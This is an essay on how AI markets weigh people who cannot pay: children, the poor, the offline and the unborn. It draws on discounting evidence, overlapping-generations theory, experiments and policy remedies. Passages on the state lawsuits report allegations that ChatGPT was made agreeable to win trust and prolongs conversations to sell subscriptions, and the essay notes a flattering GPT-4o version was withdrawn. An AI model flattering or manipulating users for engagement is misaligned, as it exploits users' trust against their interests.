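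The World Bank and UNICEF estimate that about half of all people in extreme poverty are children, although children are less than a third of the world's population. Families may also divide their budgets unevenly. Geoffrey Dunbar, Arthur Lewbel and Krishna Pendakur used a collective model to estimate how families in Malawi shared their resources. They found that standard measures, which assume an equal division, understate how many children are poor.

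Free plans help in countries where most families own a phone. In the United States, Common Sense Media found that phone ownership among children is fairly even across income levels, but computer access is not. A poor American teenager can ask a free chatbot about algebra, but she may have to use a small screen, without the software her classmates use. The Alan Turing Institute found a wider divide in Britain, where about half of the children it surveyed at private schools used generative AI, compared with fewer than one in five at state schools.

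More money for poor families would close much of this gap. It would do less for a child who, like the borrower with the misleading loan offer, is harmed by somebody else's use of AI. If a boy uses a company's image generator to make a humiliating fake picture of a classmate, her parents aren't the company's customers, even if they are rich and devoted to her.

### Protection by lawsuit

Governments can protect children whether or not their parents buy anything. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. All of the eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June, before any other state.

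Eight states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then exposed those users to dangerous medical advice and encouragement to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that it will keep adding to them.

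These are allegations, and some may be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may predate OpenAI's August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is any less dangerous.

Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI provides ChatGPT in exchange for money, "valuable consumer data," or both. On this view, a child on a free plan takes part in a commercial exchange, and consumer law protects them. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* adds that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting children's data without notice and parental consent. That would protect children partly by giving their parents more control, so it would have some of the weaknesses of relying on parents to represent their children.

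A lawsuit can also make ignoring a child expensive for a company. Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, about as much as 42 years of payments for ChatGPT Plus. If a company saw a 1% chance of paying the full penalty over a particular child, its expected cost would be $100, even if neither the child nor her parents ever spent anything. The actual figure depends on how courts count violations and whether the state wins. But unlike parents' spending, the penalty doesn't get smaller when the parents are poor.

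The timing somewhat supports the view that legal pressure works. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but introduced parental controls only in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. It released the teen version eleven weeks after Florida sued. OpenAI may have been planning both changes already, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused them. But hundreds of millions of people had adopted ChatGPT before it had basic tools for parents, so parents' purchases had evidently not made those tools urgent for OpenAI.

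Competition may be one reason. If a company's safeguards make teenagers use its chatbot less, some will switch to a rival that has none. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement, then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has also called for policies that apply to the whole AI industry. These appeals are self-interested, but they describe a real problem that a parent can't solve by paying one company.

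The threat of large legal penalties for serving children badly may lead a company not to serve them at all, as Common Sense Media has urged OpenAI to do for now. That could protect teenagers from real harm, but it would also deprive them of any benefit they get from AI and of the influence that comes from using it. Attorneys general, like parents, are also proxies for children, since they answer to voters and children can't vote.

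### Customers of the future

A company may count children's future spending, as it does with the student in Hyderabad. Consider a 13-year-old who has a one-in-twenty chance of buying a $20-a-month subscription at 18 and keeping it for ten years. One in twenty is roughly the share of ChatGPT users who pay now. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, that chance is worth about $50 today. The same chance for a nine-year-old is worth about $34. An adult who is certain to pay for the next ten years is worth about $1,620.

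The child's future spending gives her some weight, but only about 3% of the adult's. That figure would be higher if teenagers were more likely than other users to become subscribers, and lower for a girl in a poor village.

The prospect of future sales also gives a company a stronger reason to keep a child as a customer than to serve her well. The two goals can align, as when a chatbot explains fractions so clearly that she trusts it for years. But they can conflict if a chatbot writes all her essays, which may leave her a worse writer and so more likely to pay for help at 25. Florida makes a related allegation about users in general, that ChatGPT prolongs conversations partly to draw people into more expensive subscriptions.

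Even a company willing to wait for a return can't be sure of profiting from a child's long-term good. If its chatbot teaches her to reason well, she will take that ability with her when she switches to a competitor that paid nothing to teach her.

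## Can a market hear people who are not yet born?

A girl who will be born in 2060 can't subscribe to anything today. She can't borrow against her future wages, because a lender needs someone to sign the contract, and nobody can send her money. Her weight in the payment formula is therefore zero. A ten-year-old at least has parents who know her, but this girl's parents may not have been born yet either.

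Most of what AI companies decide this year will never affect people who are not yet born, because AI products change quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and developers replace whole models every year or so. A few choices could last longer. For example, a tokenizer that handles Amharic badly can carry over into models that other people build later. The largest claimed effect is human extinction. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The statement gave no estimate of that risk.

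### Owners who plan to sell

People who trust markets have a good argument that markets can respond to people who are not yet born. A forester of 60 who plants oaks won't live to cut them, but she can sell the young wood to a man of 40. He can later sell it to someone who hasn't been born yet, who can sell the timber in 2130. Each buyer will pay more if they expect the next one to, so the wants of people in 2130 affect what the forester earns now, even if she never thinks about them. Owners of long-lived assets therefore act as proxies for later buyers. The same is true of an AI company's shareholders. If the company does something in 2026 that will ruin its market in 2050, anyone who foresees this will pay less for its shares today.

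This works only if buyers look that far ahead, which is hard to test because the price of a share or a field combines income from next year with income from the next century. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, found a way to separate the two. In England, Wales and Singapore, people can buy a home forever, as a freehold, or for a fixed number of years, as a leasehold. Leaseholders pay nearly the whole cost at the start and can rent out or sell the home, but it goes back to the freeholder when the lease ends. If two flats are identical except that one is freehold and the other has 100 years left on its lease, the difference in price is what buyers will pay now to have the flat after those 100 years.

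The team had records of almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013, and about 380,000 private home sales in Singapore between 1995 and 2013. They compared homes sold in the same small area at about the same time, and adjusted for differences such as size and age.

| Place | Years left on the lease | Price gap compared with a freehold |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 80–99 | 16% |
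| England and Wales | 100–124 | 10% |
| England and Wales | 125–149 | 8% |
| England and Wales | 150–300 | 3% |
| England and Wales | 700 or more | about 0 |
| Singapore | 71–85 | 24% |
| Singapore | 96–100 | 12% |

Buyers were therefore paying about a tenth of the price of a flat for years that hardly any of them would live to see. In about 29,000 London rental listings, landlords asked much the same rent whatever the length of the lease, which suggests that leasehold flats were not worse. Freeholders and leaseholders also had similar incomes and other characteristics, so a stronger wish to leave something to their children probably doesn't explain why some buyers paid more.

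A discount rate is the percentage by which people mark down a sum of money for each year they must wait for it. If buyers discount at a rate r and rents grow at a rate g, the price gap for a lease with T years left is:

gap = e^(−(r − g)T)

Homes have typically returned at least 6.5% a year after inflation, while rents have grown by 0.7% at most. With those figures and a 100-year lease, the gap should be e^(−5.8), or 0.3%. The actual gap was 10–15%. A gap of 15% requires r − g to be 1.9%, because e^(−1.9) is 0.15. Adding back the growth in rents gives 2.6%, and Giglio and colleagues conclude that buyers discount income more than a century away at less than this rate. (By the same formula, a gap of 10% would imply about 3%.)

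Later studies make the figure less certain. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, 2017) used older sales and estimated a rate of about 3% at 100 years after subtracting rent growth, compared with 1.9% above. The higher rate would shrink the gap to 5%. *Rates of discount past* (Silva and Szumilo, 2026) repeated the British study with public records for the same places and years. It found the same basic pattern, but the pattern vanished in comparisons of flats within the same building, or of flats whose leases had originally been the same length. Buildings with shorter leases may therefore be less attractive in ways that the records don't show.

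The housing market offers some evidence that owners look beyond their own lifetimes, but relying on 2.6% as a measure of how far they look would be unwise.

### A million dollars in a hundred years

Even a low discount rate removes most of the value of a distant benefit. The value today of a sum that arrives in t years is:

value today = future value / (1 + r)^t

| Discount rate | $1 million in 100 years | $1 million in 200 years |
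|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370,000 | $137,000 |
| 2.6% | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 5% | $7,600 | $58 |
| 7% | $1,150 | $1.33 |

According to Giglio and colleagues, the US government's budget office recommended discount rates of 1% to 7% for decisions affecting several generations. Across that range, the present value of the same benefit received in 100 years varies by a factor of about 320.

Suppose an AI company could spend $20,000 now on a safeguard that people in 2126 would value at $1 million, and could somehow collect the money from them. Discounted at 2.6% a year, the safeguard is worth $77,000 today, so the company should pay for it. At 5% it is worth $7,600, which is less than it costs. Arguably the rate should be lower than the one for homes, because rents are a risky income that tends to fall in bad times, while a safeguard is most valuable when things go badly.

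Discounting doesn't always mean caring less about future people. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, discuss a standard formula that separates two reasons for it:

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. ρ is "pure time preference," a discount on a person's welfare just because she lives later. If θ is 1, g is 2% and ρ is zero, the discount rate is 2%. People in 100 years would then be about seven times as rich as people today, so an extra dollar would do them less good.

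Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% without changing θ or g requires a ρ of 3%. The welfare of a person living in 100 years then counts for only about 5% as much as the welfare of someone alive now. Chichilnisky and colleagues think the only good reason to discount future welfare in this way is that humanity may die out first. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% a year, the welfare of a person in 100 years would still count for about 90% as much. They also point out that the discount rate could be negative if climate change left future people very poor.

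An investor may require a 5% return because her other investments earn that much, without believing that future people matter less. Chichilnisky and colleagues warn that market interest rates "do not clearly reflect social preferences," partly because financial markets have serious failures. But an AI company that discounts at 5% will turn down the $20,000 safeguard whatever its investors believe about future people.

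### What an owner cannot sell

The $20,000 safeguard depended on the unrealistic assumption that the company could collect money from people in 2126. The forester has timber to sell and a freeholder has a flat, but nobody owns the accuracy of what people will read online in 2100, and nobody can charge those people for a disaster that didn't happen. If a company prevents a harm that would have occurred long after its models are obsolete, its shareholders pay for it and receive nothing from the people the company protected.

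Owners also act as proxies only for later buyers, and not everyone born later will be one. Someone who holds a London flat for the buyers of 2120 expects to sell it to whoever can pay most. A family in 2120 that can't afford the flat has no more influence on the owner than a family with no money has on developers today.

Even the later buyers who do count will have to pay. An owner who saves a resource for them plans to sell it to them. This may be much better for them than if she had used it up, but it leaves open whether she should have owned all of it.

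### If everyone ever born could trade

Future people's absence is a missing market, but opening the market to them, even if that were possible, wouldn't necessarily make the outcome efficient. The economist Karl Shell showed this in a 1971 paper on "overlapping generations," a model in which people are born and die while the economy goes on forever.

*Welfare*, a chapter of a graduate macroeconomics textbook, contains a simple example with one good, which we can call bread. Each generation has one person, who lives for two periods, youth and old age. She has three loaves when young and one when old, and bread doesn't keep. She would like to give up a loaf in her youth and get one back in old age. But the only other person alive when she is young is old, and will be dead when the loan is due. So nobody trades, and everyone eats three loaves when young and one when old.

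If every young person gives one loaf to the old person alive at the same time, the first old person eats two loaves instead of one. Everyone after that eats two loaves in each period, instead of three when young and one when old. If utility is the logarithm of what a person eats, each later person's lifetime utility rises from log 3 + log 1, or 1.10, to log 2 + log 2, or 1.39. The change makes everyone better off, so the original outcome was inefficient.

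Economists used to think the market failed because people who live at different times can't trade. Shell asked what would happen if everyone who will ever live could buy and sell bread for every date in a single market, open before anyone is born. If a loaf in the first period costs $1, the price must triple each period, to $3, $9, $27 and so on, for supply to equal demand. The person born in the first period has three loaves in her youth, worth $1 each, and one in her old age, worth $3, for a total of $6. She spends half on each period, which buys three loaves for her youth and one for her old age, the same as she already had. This is true of everyone after her too, so the new market changes nothing.

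In *An Interview with Karl Shell* (Spear and Wright, 2001), Shell gave the example of George Washington and Buck Rogers, a comic-strip hero who lives in the 25th century. Letting them trade makes no difference, because neither has anything the other wants.

The usual proof that markets are efficient starts by supposing that a different division of the bread would make everyone better off. Each person must have found her new share too expensive, or she would have bought it, so the new shares must cost more in total than the old ones. But they can't, because there is only the same bread to share. This contradiction proves that no such improvement exists, as long as the totals are finite. In the example, the bread is worth $4 in the first period, $12 in the second and $36 in the third, and the sum has no limit, so comparing the two totals no longer produces a contradiction.

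*The Economics of Hilbert's Hotel* (Hellwig, 2023) compares the bread economy to an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms, all occupied. If every guest moves to the next room, the first room becomes free, and nobody loses a room because there is no last one. Similarly, each young person who gives up a loaf gets one back later, and no generation goes without because there is no last generation.

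Shell, in *Overlapping Generations*, attributes the failure solely to the unlimited horizon. If the economy had a known final period, the last young person would give up a loaf and get nothing in return, so the change would no longer benefit everyone. The example also depends on people having more bread when young than when old. If they had one loaf in youth and three in old age, prices would fall over time, their sum would be finite, and the market would be efficient. More generally, the inefficiency can't arise if the interest rate stays at least as high as the economy's growth rate. Hirano and Toda (2026), in *Land, G versus R, and Infinite Debt Rollover*, note that since 1987 economists have generally expected this to hold in an economy with land and balanced growth. So Shell's problem may be rarer in practice than the bread example suggests.

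The result also gives no reason to think that markets take from future generations. The improvement moves bread from younger people to people born before them, much as a state pension does. The result does show that a market can be inefficient even when everyone takes part. In the example, though, nothing Washington does can hurt Rogers. If Washington could release an AI system that would still be causing damage in the 25th century, Rogers would have a strong reason to pay him not to, and it would matter a great deal that the two can't trade.

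### Who owns what is left

Even if none of these problems arises and the market works perfectly, how much later generations receive still depends on what they own. Richard Howarth and Richard Norgaard, economists who study natural resources, made this point in 1990.

A small invented economy illustrates the argument. It has 120 barrels of oil, which can be stored, and some perishable food. In the first period, only the older generation is alive, and it has 60 tons of food. About 30 years later, both generations are alive, and the younger one grows 360 tons. Each generation values food and oil equally in every period of its life, with logarithmic utility for both. The law assigns each generation a number of barrels, and then they trade freely.

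| Barrels the older generation owns | Oil it burns in the first period | What it consumes in the second period | What the younger generation consumes | Interest rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 barrels | 180 tons, 40 barrels | 180 tons, 40 barrels | 3.7% |
| 90 | 30 barrels | 120 tons, 30 barrels | 240 tons, 60 barrels | 2.3% |
| 60 | 20 barrels | 72 tons, 20 barrels | 288 tons, 80 barrels | 0.6% |

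If the older generation owns all the oil, it saves 80 barrels, later uses half of them, and sells the rest to the younger generation for 180 tons of food. This is what the forester does, and it helps the younger generation, which would otherwise have no oil. But the younger generation has to give up half its harvest to get it.

The interest rate comes from the price of oil. With these preferences, a barrel is worth the food a generation consumes divided by the barrels it uses. In the first row, that is 60/40, or 1.5 tons of food, in the first period and 180/40, or 4.5 tons, in the second. A barrel kept for 30 years therefore triples in value, a return of 3.7% a year. In the last row, a barrel's value rises only from 3 to 3.6 tons.

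All three rows are Pareto efficient, so Pareto efficiency gives no basis for choosing among them. It also doesn't follow that the younger generation should own more, because farming has improved so much that this generation may be richer than the older one under any of these arrangements.

Suppose the older generation can give up 40 tons of food in the first period to produce 100 tons in the second. An economist might judge whether this is worthwhile by discounting the 100 tons at the market interest rate. The result depends on who owns the oil, which is the only difference between the rows. In the first row the 100 tons are worth 33 tons today, so the project fails. In the second they are worth 50 tons and in the third 83, so it passes.

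Howarth and Norgaard (1993) draw the same lesson for cost-benefit analysis in *Intergenerational transfers and the social discount rate*. Discounting at the market rate leads to an efficient outcome if markets work well and people foresee the future correctly, but that rate depends on how much each generation passes on to the next. Norgaard writes elsewhere that the interest rate and the efficient levels of consumption and investment depend on how generations share the income from their rights to natural and other assets. An AI company that uses today's interest rate to decide how much to spend on future people therefore accepts today's division of those rights.

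Changing that division isn't enough. If 60 barrels belong to people who aren't alive in the first period, somebody has to stop the older generation from burning those barrels.

### Experiments with absent generations

*Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 paper by Hauser, Rand, Nowak and colleagues, tested whether people would leave something for a group that could never repay them. Five online players shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. If they took more, every later group got nothing.

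When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most weren't greedy, but a minority took far more than the pool could sustain. For example, if three players take 10 units each and two take 20 each, they take 70 in total, which destroys the pool.

In another version, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median, or middle, vote. If the same five people vote 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, the median is 10, so they take 50 units in total and the pool survives. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool. As *Cooperating with the future* explains, voting lets a more generous majority overrule selfish people who would take too much. It also reassures people who will hold back only if others do.

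Voting helped only when it bound everyone. If three players must follow the vote and take 10 each, while the other two are free to ignore it and take 20 each, the total is again 70. AI companies face a similar problem when some agree to a costly safeguard and others don't.

Voting protected the later players only because most voters were willing to protect them. The later players had no vote, and a selfish majority could have used the same rule to empty the pool. On the Practical Ethics blog, the researchers left open whether voting had made people feel more responsible for the future or had just given confidence to those who already did. The choice was also much simpler than most real ones, since everyone knew exactly how much was safe to take.

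A personal stake in the future can also help, which fits the argument about asset owners. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) told some players that they had a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves. These players cooperated more with the next generation, except when they also heard recordings of people chatting. The researchers suspect that the noise made the group seem larger, which made players feel less likely to benefit from what they saved.

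*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that tried giving future people a representative. Groups of three Japanese students chose between option A, which paid the group 3,600 yen, and option B, which paid 2,700 yen. If a group chose A, both options were worth 900 yen less for later groups. The three students discussed the choice and divided the money among themselves.

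In some groups, the experimenters asked one of the three members to speak for future generations. About 60% of those groups chose the sustainable option, B, compared with 28% of groups without such a member. That is a large effect for a change that gave future groups no money or legal rights, but about 40% of the groups with such a member still took the extra 900 yen.

Students in a laboratory may behave differently from other people. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* reports experiments that used the same kind of game with the general public in Bangladesh, where rural and urban groups made different choices. The representative's task was also unusually easy, because she knew later groups would want more money. Someone speaking for people in 2126 has to guess whether they will want AI companions, or how much privacy they would give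 up for better medicine. In Baum's terms, a representative can give future people standing but can't measure their preferences.

### A commissioner in Wales

Wales has a permanent office with a role like that of the student who spoke for later groups. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, appointed by Welsh ministers for seven years. The commissioner must act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs and encourage public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do.

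The commissioner can advise public bodies, such as councils and health boards, and review how well they take account of the long term. A body that receives recommendations after a review must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same goal. It must also publish its response. But the commissioner can't cancel a decision or fine anyone.

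The best-known test was a plan for a new stretch of motorway around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and its effect on the environment, so it is hard to tell how much difference her opposition made.

The commissioner's powers cover Welsh public bodies, not private companies. The commissioner could examine whether a health board has thought about the long-term effects of relying on AI, but not how OpenAI trains the model. The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board has much more power, though only over one company.

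Offices like these also depend on the people now in power. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001, and some legislators came to resent its interference and its cost. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another.

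## Which remedies reach which people?

It helps to sort remedies by the problem they fix, because someone who gets online may still lack a way to pay or money to spend. Internet connections, payment systems and lower prices improve access. Cash and vouchers give people purchasing power. Governments and donors can also buy AI on other people's behalf.

People without purchasing power fall into four overlapping groups: poor adults, people who are offline or have no means of payment, children, and people not yet born. A remedy can give someone a useful product without giving her any influence over it. For example, if a ministry buys a chatbot for every citizen, the developer has more reason to please the ministry than to please the citizens.

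### Connections, payments and prices

Phone companies build most mobile networks, and many governments charge them a levy to pay for service in unprofitable areas. A person who gets online can use and rate free products, but also needs electricity and, for most chatbots, the ability to read. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity in 2024, and 89% of the region's ten-year-olds couldn't read and understand a simple text.

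Mobile money helps people who have cash but no bank account. A customer gives cash to a local shopkeeper, who credits it to her phone number, and she can then make payments from a menu on a basic phone. It can also raise incomes. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that M-Pesa, Kenya's main mobile-money service, had lifted 2% of the country's households out of poverty. Providers cover their costs from fees, so mobile money can keep running without donors. But it gives users influence over an AI company only if the company accepts mobile money and they have money to spare.

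Companies can also charge less in poorer countries. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50, less than a quarter of the price of ChatGPT Plus. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026) reports that the free offer that followed lasted a year. At the local prices assumed earlier, $4.50 is about 4% of the monthly budget of someone who lives on $10 a day, and 19% of the monthly budget of the average person in extreme poverty.

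A regional price can increase a group's total weight while reducing the weight of each subscriber. Suppose 1,000 students in a city would subscribe at $20 a month and 8,000 would subscribe at $4.50. The lower price raises the company's monthly revenue from $20,000 to $36,000, so the students together count for 80% more, but each subscriber counts for less than a quarter as much as someone who pays $20 elsewhere. The discount is likely to last only if enough extra people subscribe to make up for the lower price. If just 4,000 students subscribed, revenue would fall to $18,000, and the company would have a reason to raise the price again.

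### AI on a basic phone

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for tools that work where electricity, internet connections and good devices are scarce. Some use a model small enough to run offline on a phone. Others use a large model in a data center, which people reach by text message or voice call. One of these, Ask Viamo Anything, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so callers don't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

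Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, has some of the best evidence behind it. In a randomized trial in Ghana, students used it for two 30-minute sessions a week over eight months. According to the World Bank, their scores rose by roughly an extra year of learning, at a cost of only about $5 per student. They used Rori on top of their normal lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the extra hour of practice each week.

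Technology is making such tools cheaper. The report says the price of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in 2022 to a few cents in 2024. But a tool for people who can't pay may never earn back even a small cost. Earlier services that gave farmers advice by phone had the same problem. An expert quoted by Devex said such a service will "go under" unless it reaches national scale, where small fees can cover its costs.

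Small AI probably reaches more people than any other access remedy. It can serve poor adults, people who are offline and, as Rori shows, children whose parents have nothing to spend. It does much less to give them influence over the companies that build the largest models. PROMPTS, a service that answers Kenyan mothers' questions in Swahili, runs on an adapted version of Llama, an open model from Meta. In a trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often than other women. But Meta gets no fee when a mother uses the service, and it may never learn whether the answer helped her. If she influences anyone, it is the people who work for the organization that runs PROMPTS.

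That organization also depends on Meta's earlier decision to release its model. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. If companies stop releasing open models, local organizations can keep using the old ones but will fall behind.

### Cash or a voucher?

Cash lets poor people decide what they need, and they usually need other things more than AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed an American experiment that gave low-income participants between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. People who received the larger payments increased their spending most on food, rent and transport.

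Giving poor people cash is an expensive way to influence an AI company. In the example of 100 people, B beats A if each of the ten poor adults spends a little over $16 a month on AI. If they spend 2% of any extra income on AI, each needs about $800 more a month to reach that amount. It would be wonderful to give them that money, but the effect on chatbots would be a minor reason to do it.

A voucher that people can spend only on AI has a much larger effect per dollar. The table shows what would happen if an outside donor offered a voucher of $5 a month to people who now spend nothing, depending on who uses it. The last two rows instead assume that the donor offers it to all 80 living people and that adults add it to their current spending.

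| Who uses a $5 voucher on AI | Cost of vouchers used | Spending for A | Spending for B | Developer builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200 | $40 | A |
| All fifty non-spenders, including the unborn | $250 | $200 | $290 | B |
| Poor adults and children | $150 | $200 | $190 | A |
| Poor adults only, because parents spend the children's vouchers on something else | $50 | $200 | $90 | A |
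| All 80 living people | $400 | $250 | $390 | B |
| The 60 living adults only | $300 | $250 | $290 | B |

Twenty of the fifty non-spenders are not yet born, so nobody can give them a voucher. B would win easily if all fifty could use one, but without those twenty it falls $10 short. B would win with a voucher worth slightly more than $5.33, provided that parents spent the children's share as the children would wish.

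Offering the voucher to every living person costs more but is more reliable. Design B wins even if parents divert all the children's vouchers, because the forty light spenders also prefer it. People not yet born get the safeguards they need only because enough living people happen to want the same design.

Malta has introduced something close to a voucher. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with the government to offer ChatGPT Plus to all Maltese citizens. According to Quartz, the subscription lasts a year, and people need a digital identity account and must complete a free AI course to get it. Thian explains in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access* that they can choose Microsoft's Copilot instead. Because people can take their voucher to a competitor, each company has to please them.

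Malta is rich by world standards, and its plan starts with people who can complete an online course. A Maltese user who, like the student in Hyderabad, may subscribe when the free year ends matters more to the companies than one who can't afford to.

### An equal share of the computers

In May 2024, Altman suggested that governments might one day offer "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity behind a future model, GPT-7, which they could use, resell or donate, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024). In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he mentioned a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but added that just making AI much cheaper might be enough.

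Giving everyone the same amount of computing has a very different effect if people can resell it. Suppose each of the 80 living people in the example receives one unit, and the developer follows use instead of revenue. People who prefer B start with 70 units and people who prefer A with 10. OpenAI says that its typical power user uses seven times as much computing as its typical user. If the ten heavy spenders, who prefer A, buy units from the others until they reach that ratio, they end up with four units each, and everyone else keeps four-sevenths of a unit. Each side then uses 40 units, so B no longer leads.

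Poor people would probably sell more than this, which would let A win. They would have good reason to sell, since the money might pay for school fees. A ban on resale would preserve their influence over AI, but it would leave them with a share they may have little use for. Someone without a phone or an internet connection would get nothing from a share she couldn't sell.

Altman's later proposals have moved towards ownership. In April 2026 he said he believed in a universal basic income less than he once had, and Weeks quotes him as calling for "collective ownership" of computing, company shares or something else. That month OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI and other companies and could pay the returns to every citizen. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the paper doesn't specify where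 the money would come from. Altman has elsewhere suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year.

For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $25 billion a year, or about $74 per American. Divided among everyone on Earth, it would be about $3 each. A fund for "every citizen" of a rich country leaves out most of the world's poor, including people affected by its companies' products. The 2021 essay in which Altman introduced the levy also limited payments to citizens over 18. People not yet born could receive payments as adults if the fund still existed, but that would be too late to influence what developers build now.

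In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) returned to a worldwide goal, a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) for everyone on Earth. They didn't say who would pay. Even at $5 a month per person, serving 8.2 billion people would cost about $490 billion a year, roughly two-thirds of what the World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to invest in infrastructure in 2026.

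OpenAI calls its policy ideas "intentionally early and exploratory," and it's fair to judge them as a first draft, but they lack the part that poor people would need most. Stanford's *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, an opinion piece on several proposals for public stakes in AI, complains that none explains how a citizen would get a share, hold it or receive any money from it. OpenAI's record also gives some reason for doubt. Tech Policy Press points out that the company lobbied against a California bill that would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and community groups. The bill mainly concerned safety rules, however, so OpenAI may have had no objection to the cluster itself.

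### Buying on other people's behalf

A voucher affects the developer only by adding to its revenue, so a donor could skip the vouchers and pay the developer directly for design B. In the example, $161 a month would be enough, because it would bring monthly spending on B to $201. A donor can do this for people not yet born, who can't receive cash, vouchers or shares. But the developer would be following the donor's opinion of what those people need.

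South Korea plans to give all 51 million residents a free chatbot with no usage limits, starting in December 2026, according to Kim (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*. Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, reports that the program runs through 2030 and that at least half of the models must be Korean. That condition serves Korea's AI industry but may not matter to ordinary users. Unlimited use could become very expensive, and Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, describes the cost of running the models as uncertain.

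The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026) reports that the education ministry also plans to give university students free access to paid AI services from March 2027. Officials presumably don't expect the national chatbot to meet every student's needs. Public purchases can reach poor adults and children within a country, but a Korean program doesn't help children in Malawi.

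These programs mostly buy products that already exist or soon will. A company that could make something new for poor people wants a good price before it builds a factory, because once the factory is built, buyers can offer a price that barely covers production. The company will often accept, since it has already spent the money on the factory. A company that foresees this may not build it.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price once it exists. The economist Michael Kremer helped develop this approach for vaccines. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received an extra $3.50 a dose for some early doses.

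Each company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much it promised to supply. The goal was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million, or 15%, could earn 15% of the money:

0.15 × $1.5 billion = $225 million

That money paid a $3.50 bonus on each of about 64 million of the 300 million doses the manufacturer would supply over ten years. A country had to ask for the vaccine and usually pay a small part of the price, so a product that no health ministry wanted would have earned nothing.

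Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the program had helped immunize more than 150 million children and had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is encouraging, but one comparison between two vaccines can't isolate the effect of the commitment. Pneumococcal vaccines were already on sale or close to completion in 2009, so the program is better evidence that a commitment can get companies to expand production than that it can get them to invent something. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that much of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, two large companies that didn't need it.

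No donor seems to have made a promise of this kind for an AI model. Governments more often pay for inputs. For example, India's national AI program supplied a local company with the chips to train a model for Indian languages. The developer gets that help even if few people later use the model. A commitment might instead offer $2 for each of the first 10 million children who use a voice-based Amharic tutor for a school year and pass an independent test. The donor would pay at most $20 million, and nothing if nobody built a working tutor.

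The hard part is writing the specification. A vaccine dose stays the same after a regulator approves it, but a company can update a model every month. If the contract rewards test scores, the company may build a tutor that drills children on the test. A donor could include protections for people who never use the tutor, or even for later generations, but someone would have to decide what those protections are and how to check them.

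### When the payer isn't the user

Economists who study foreign aid often say its feedback loop is broken. Customers who dislike a product can stop paying for it, and citizens who dislike a public service can vote against the government that runs it. In foreign aid, the taxpayers and donors who pay for a service live far from the people who use it, and the users can neither withhold the money nor vote the donors out.

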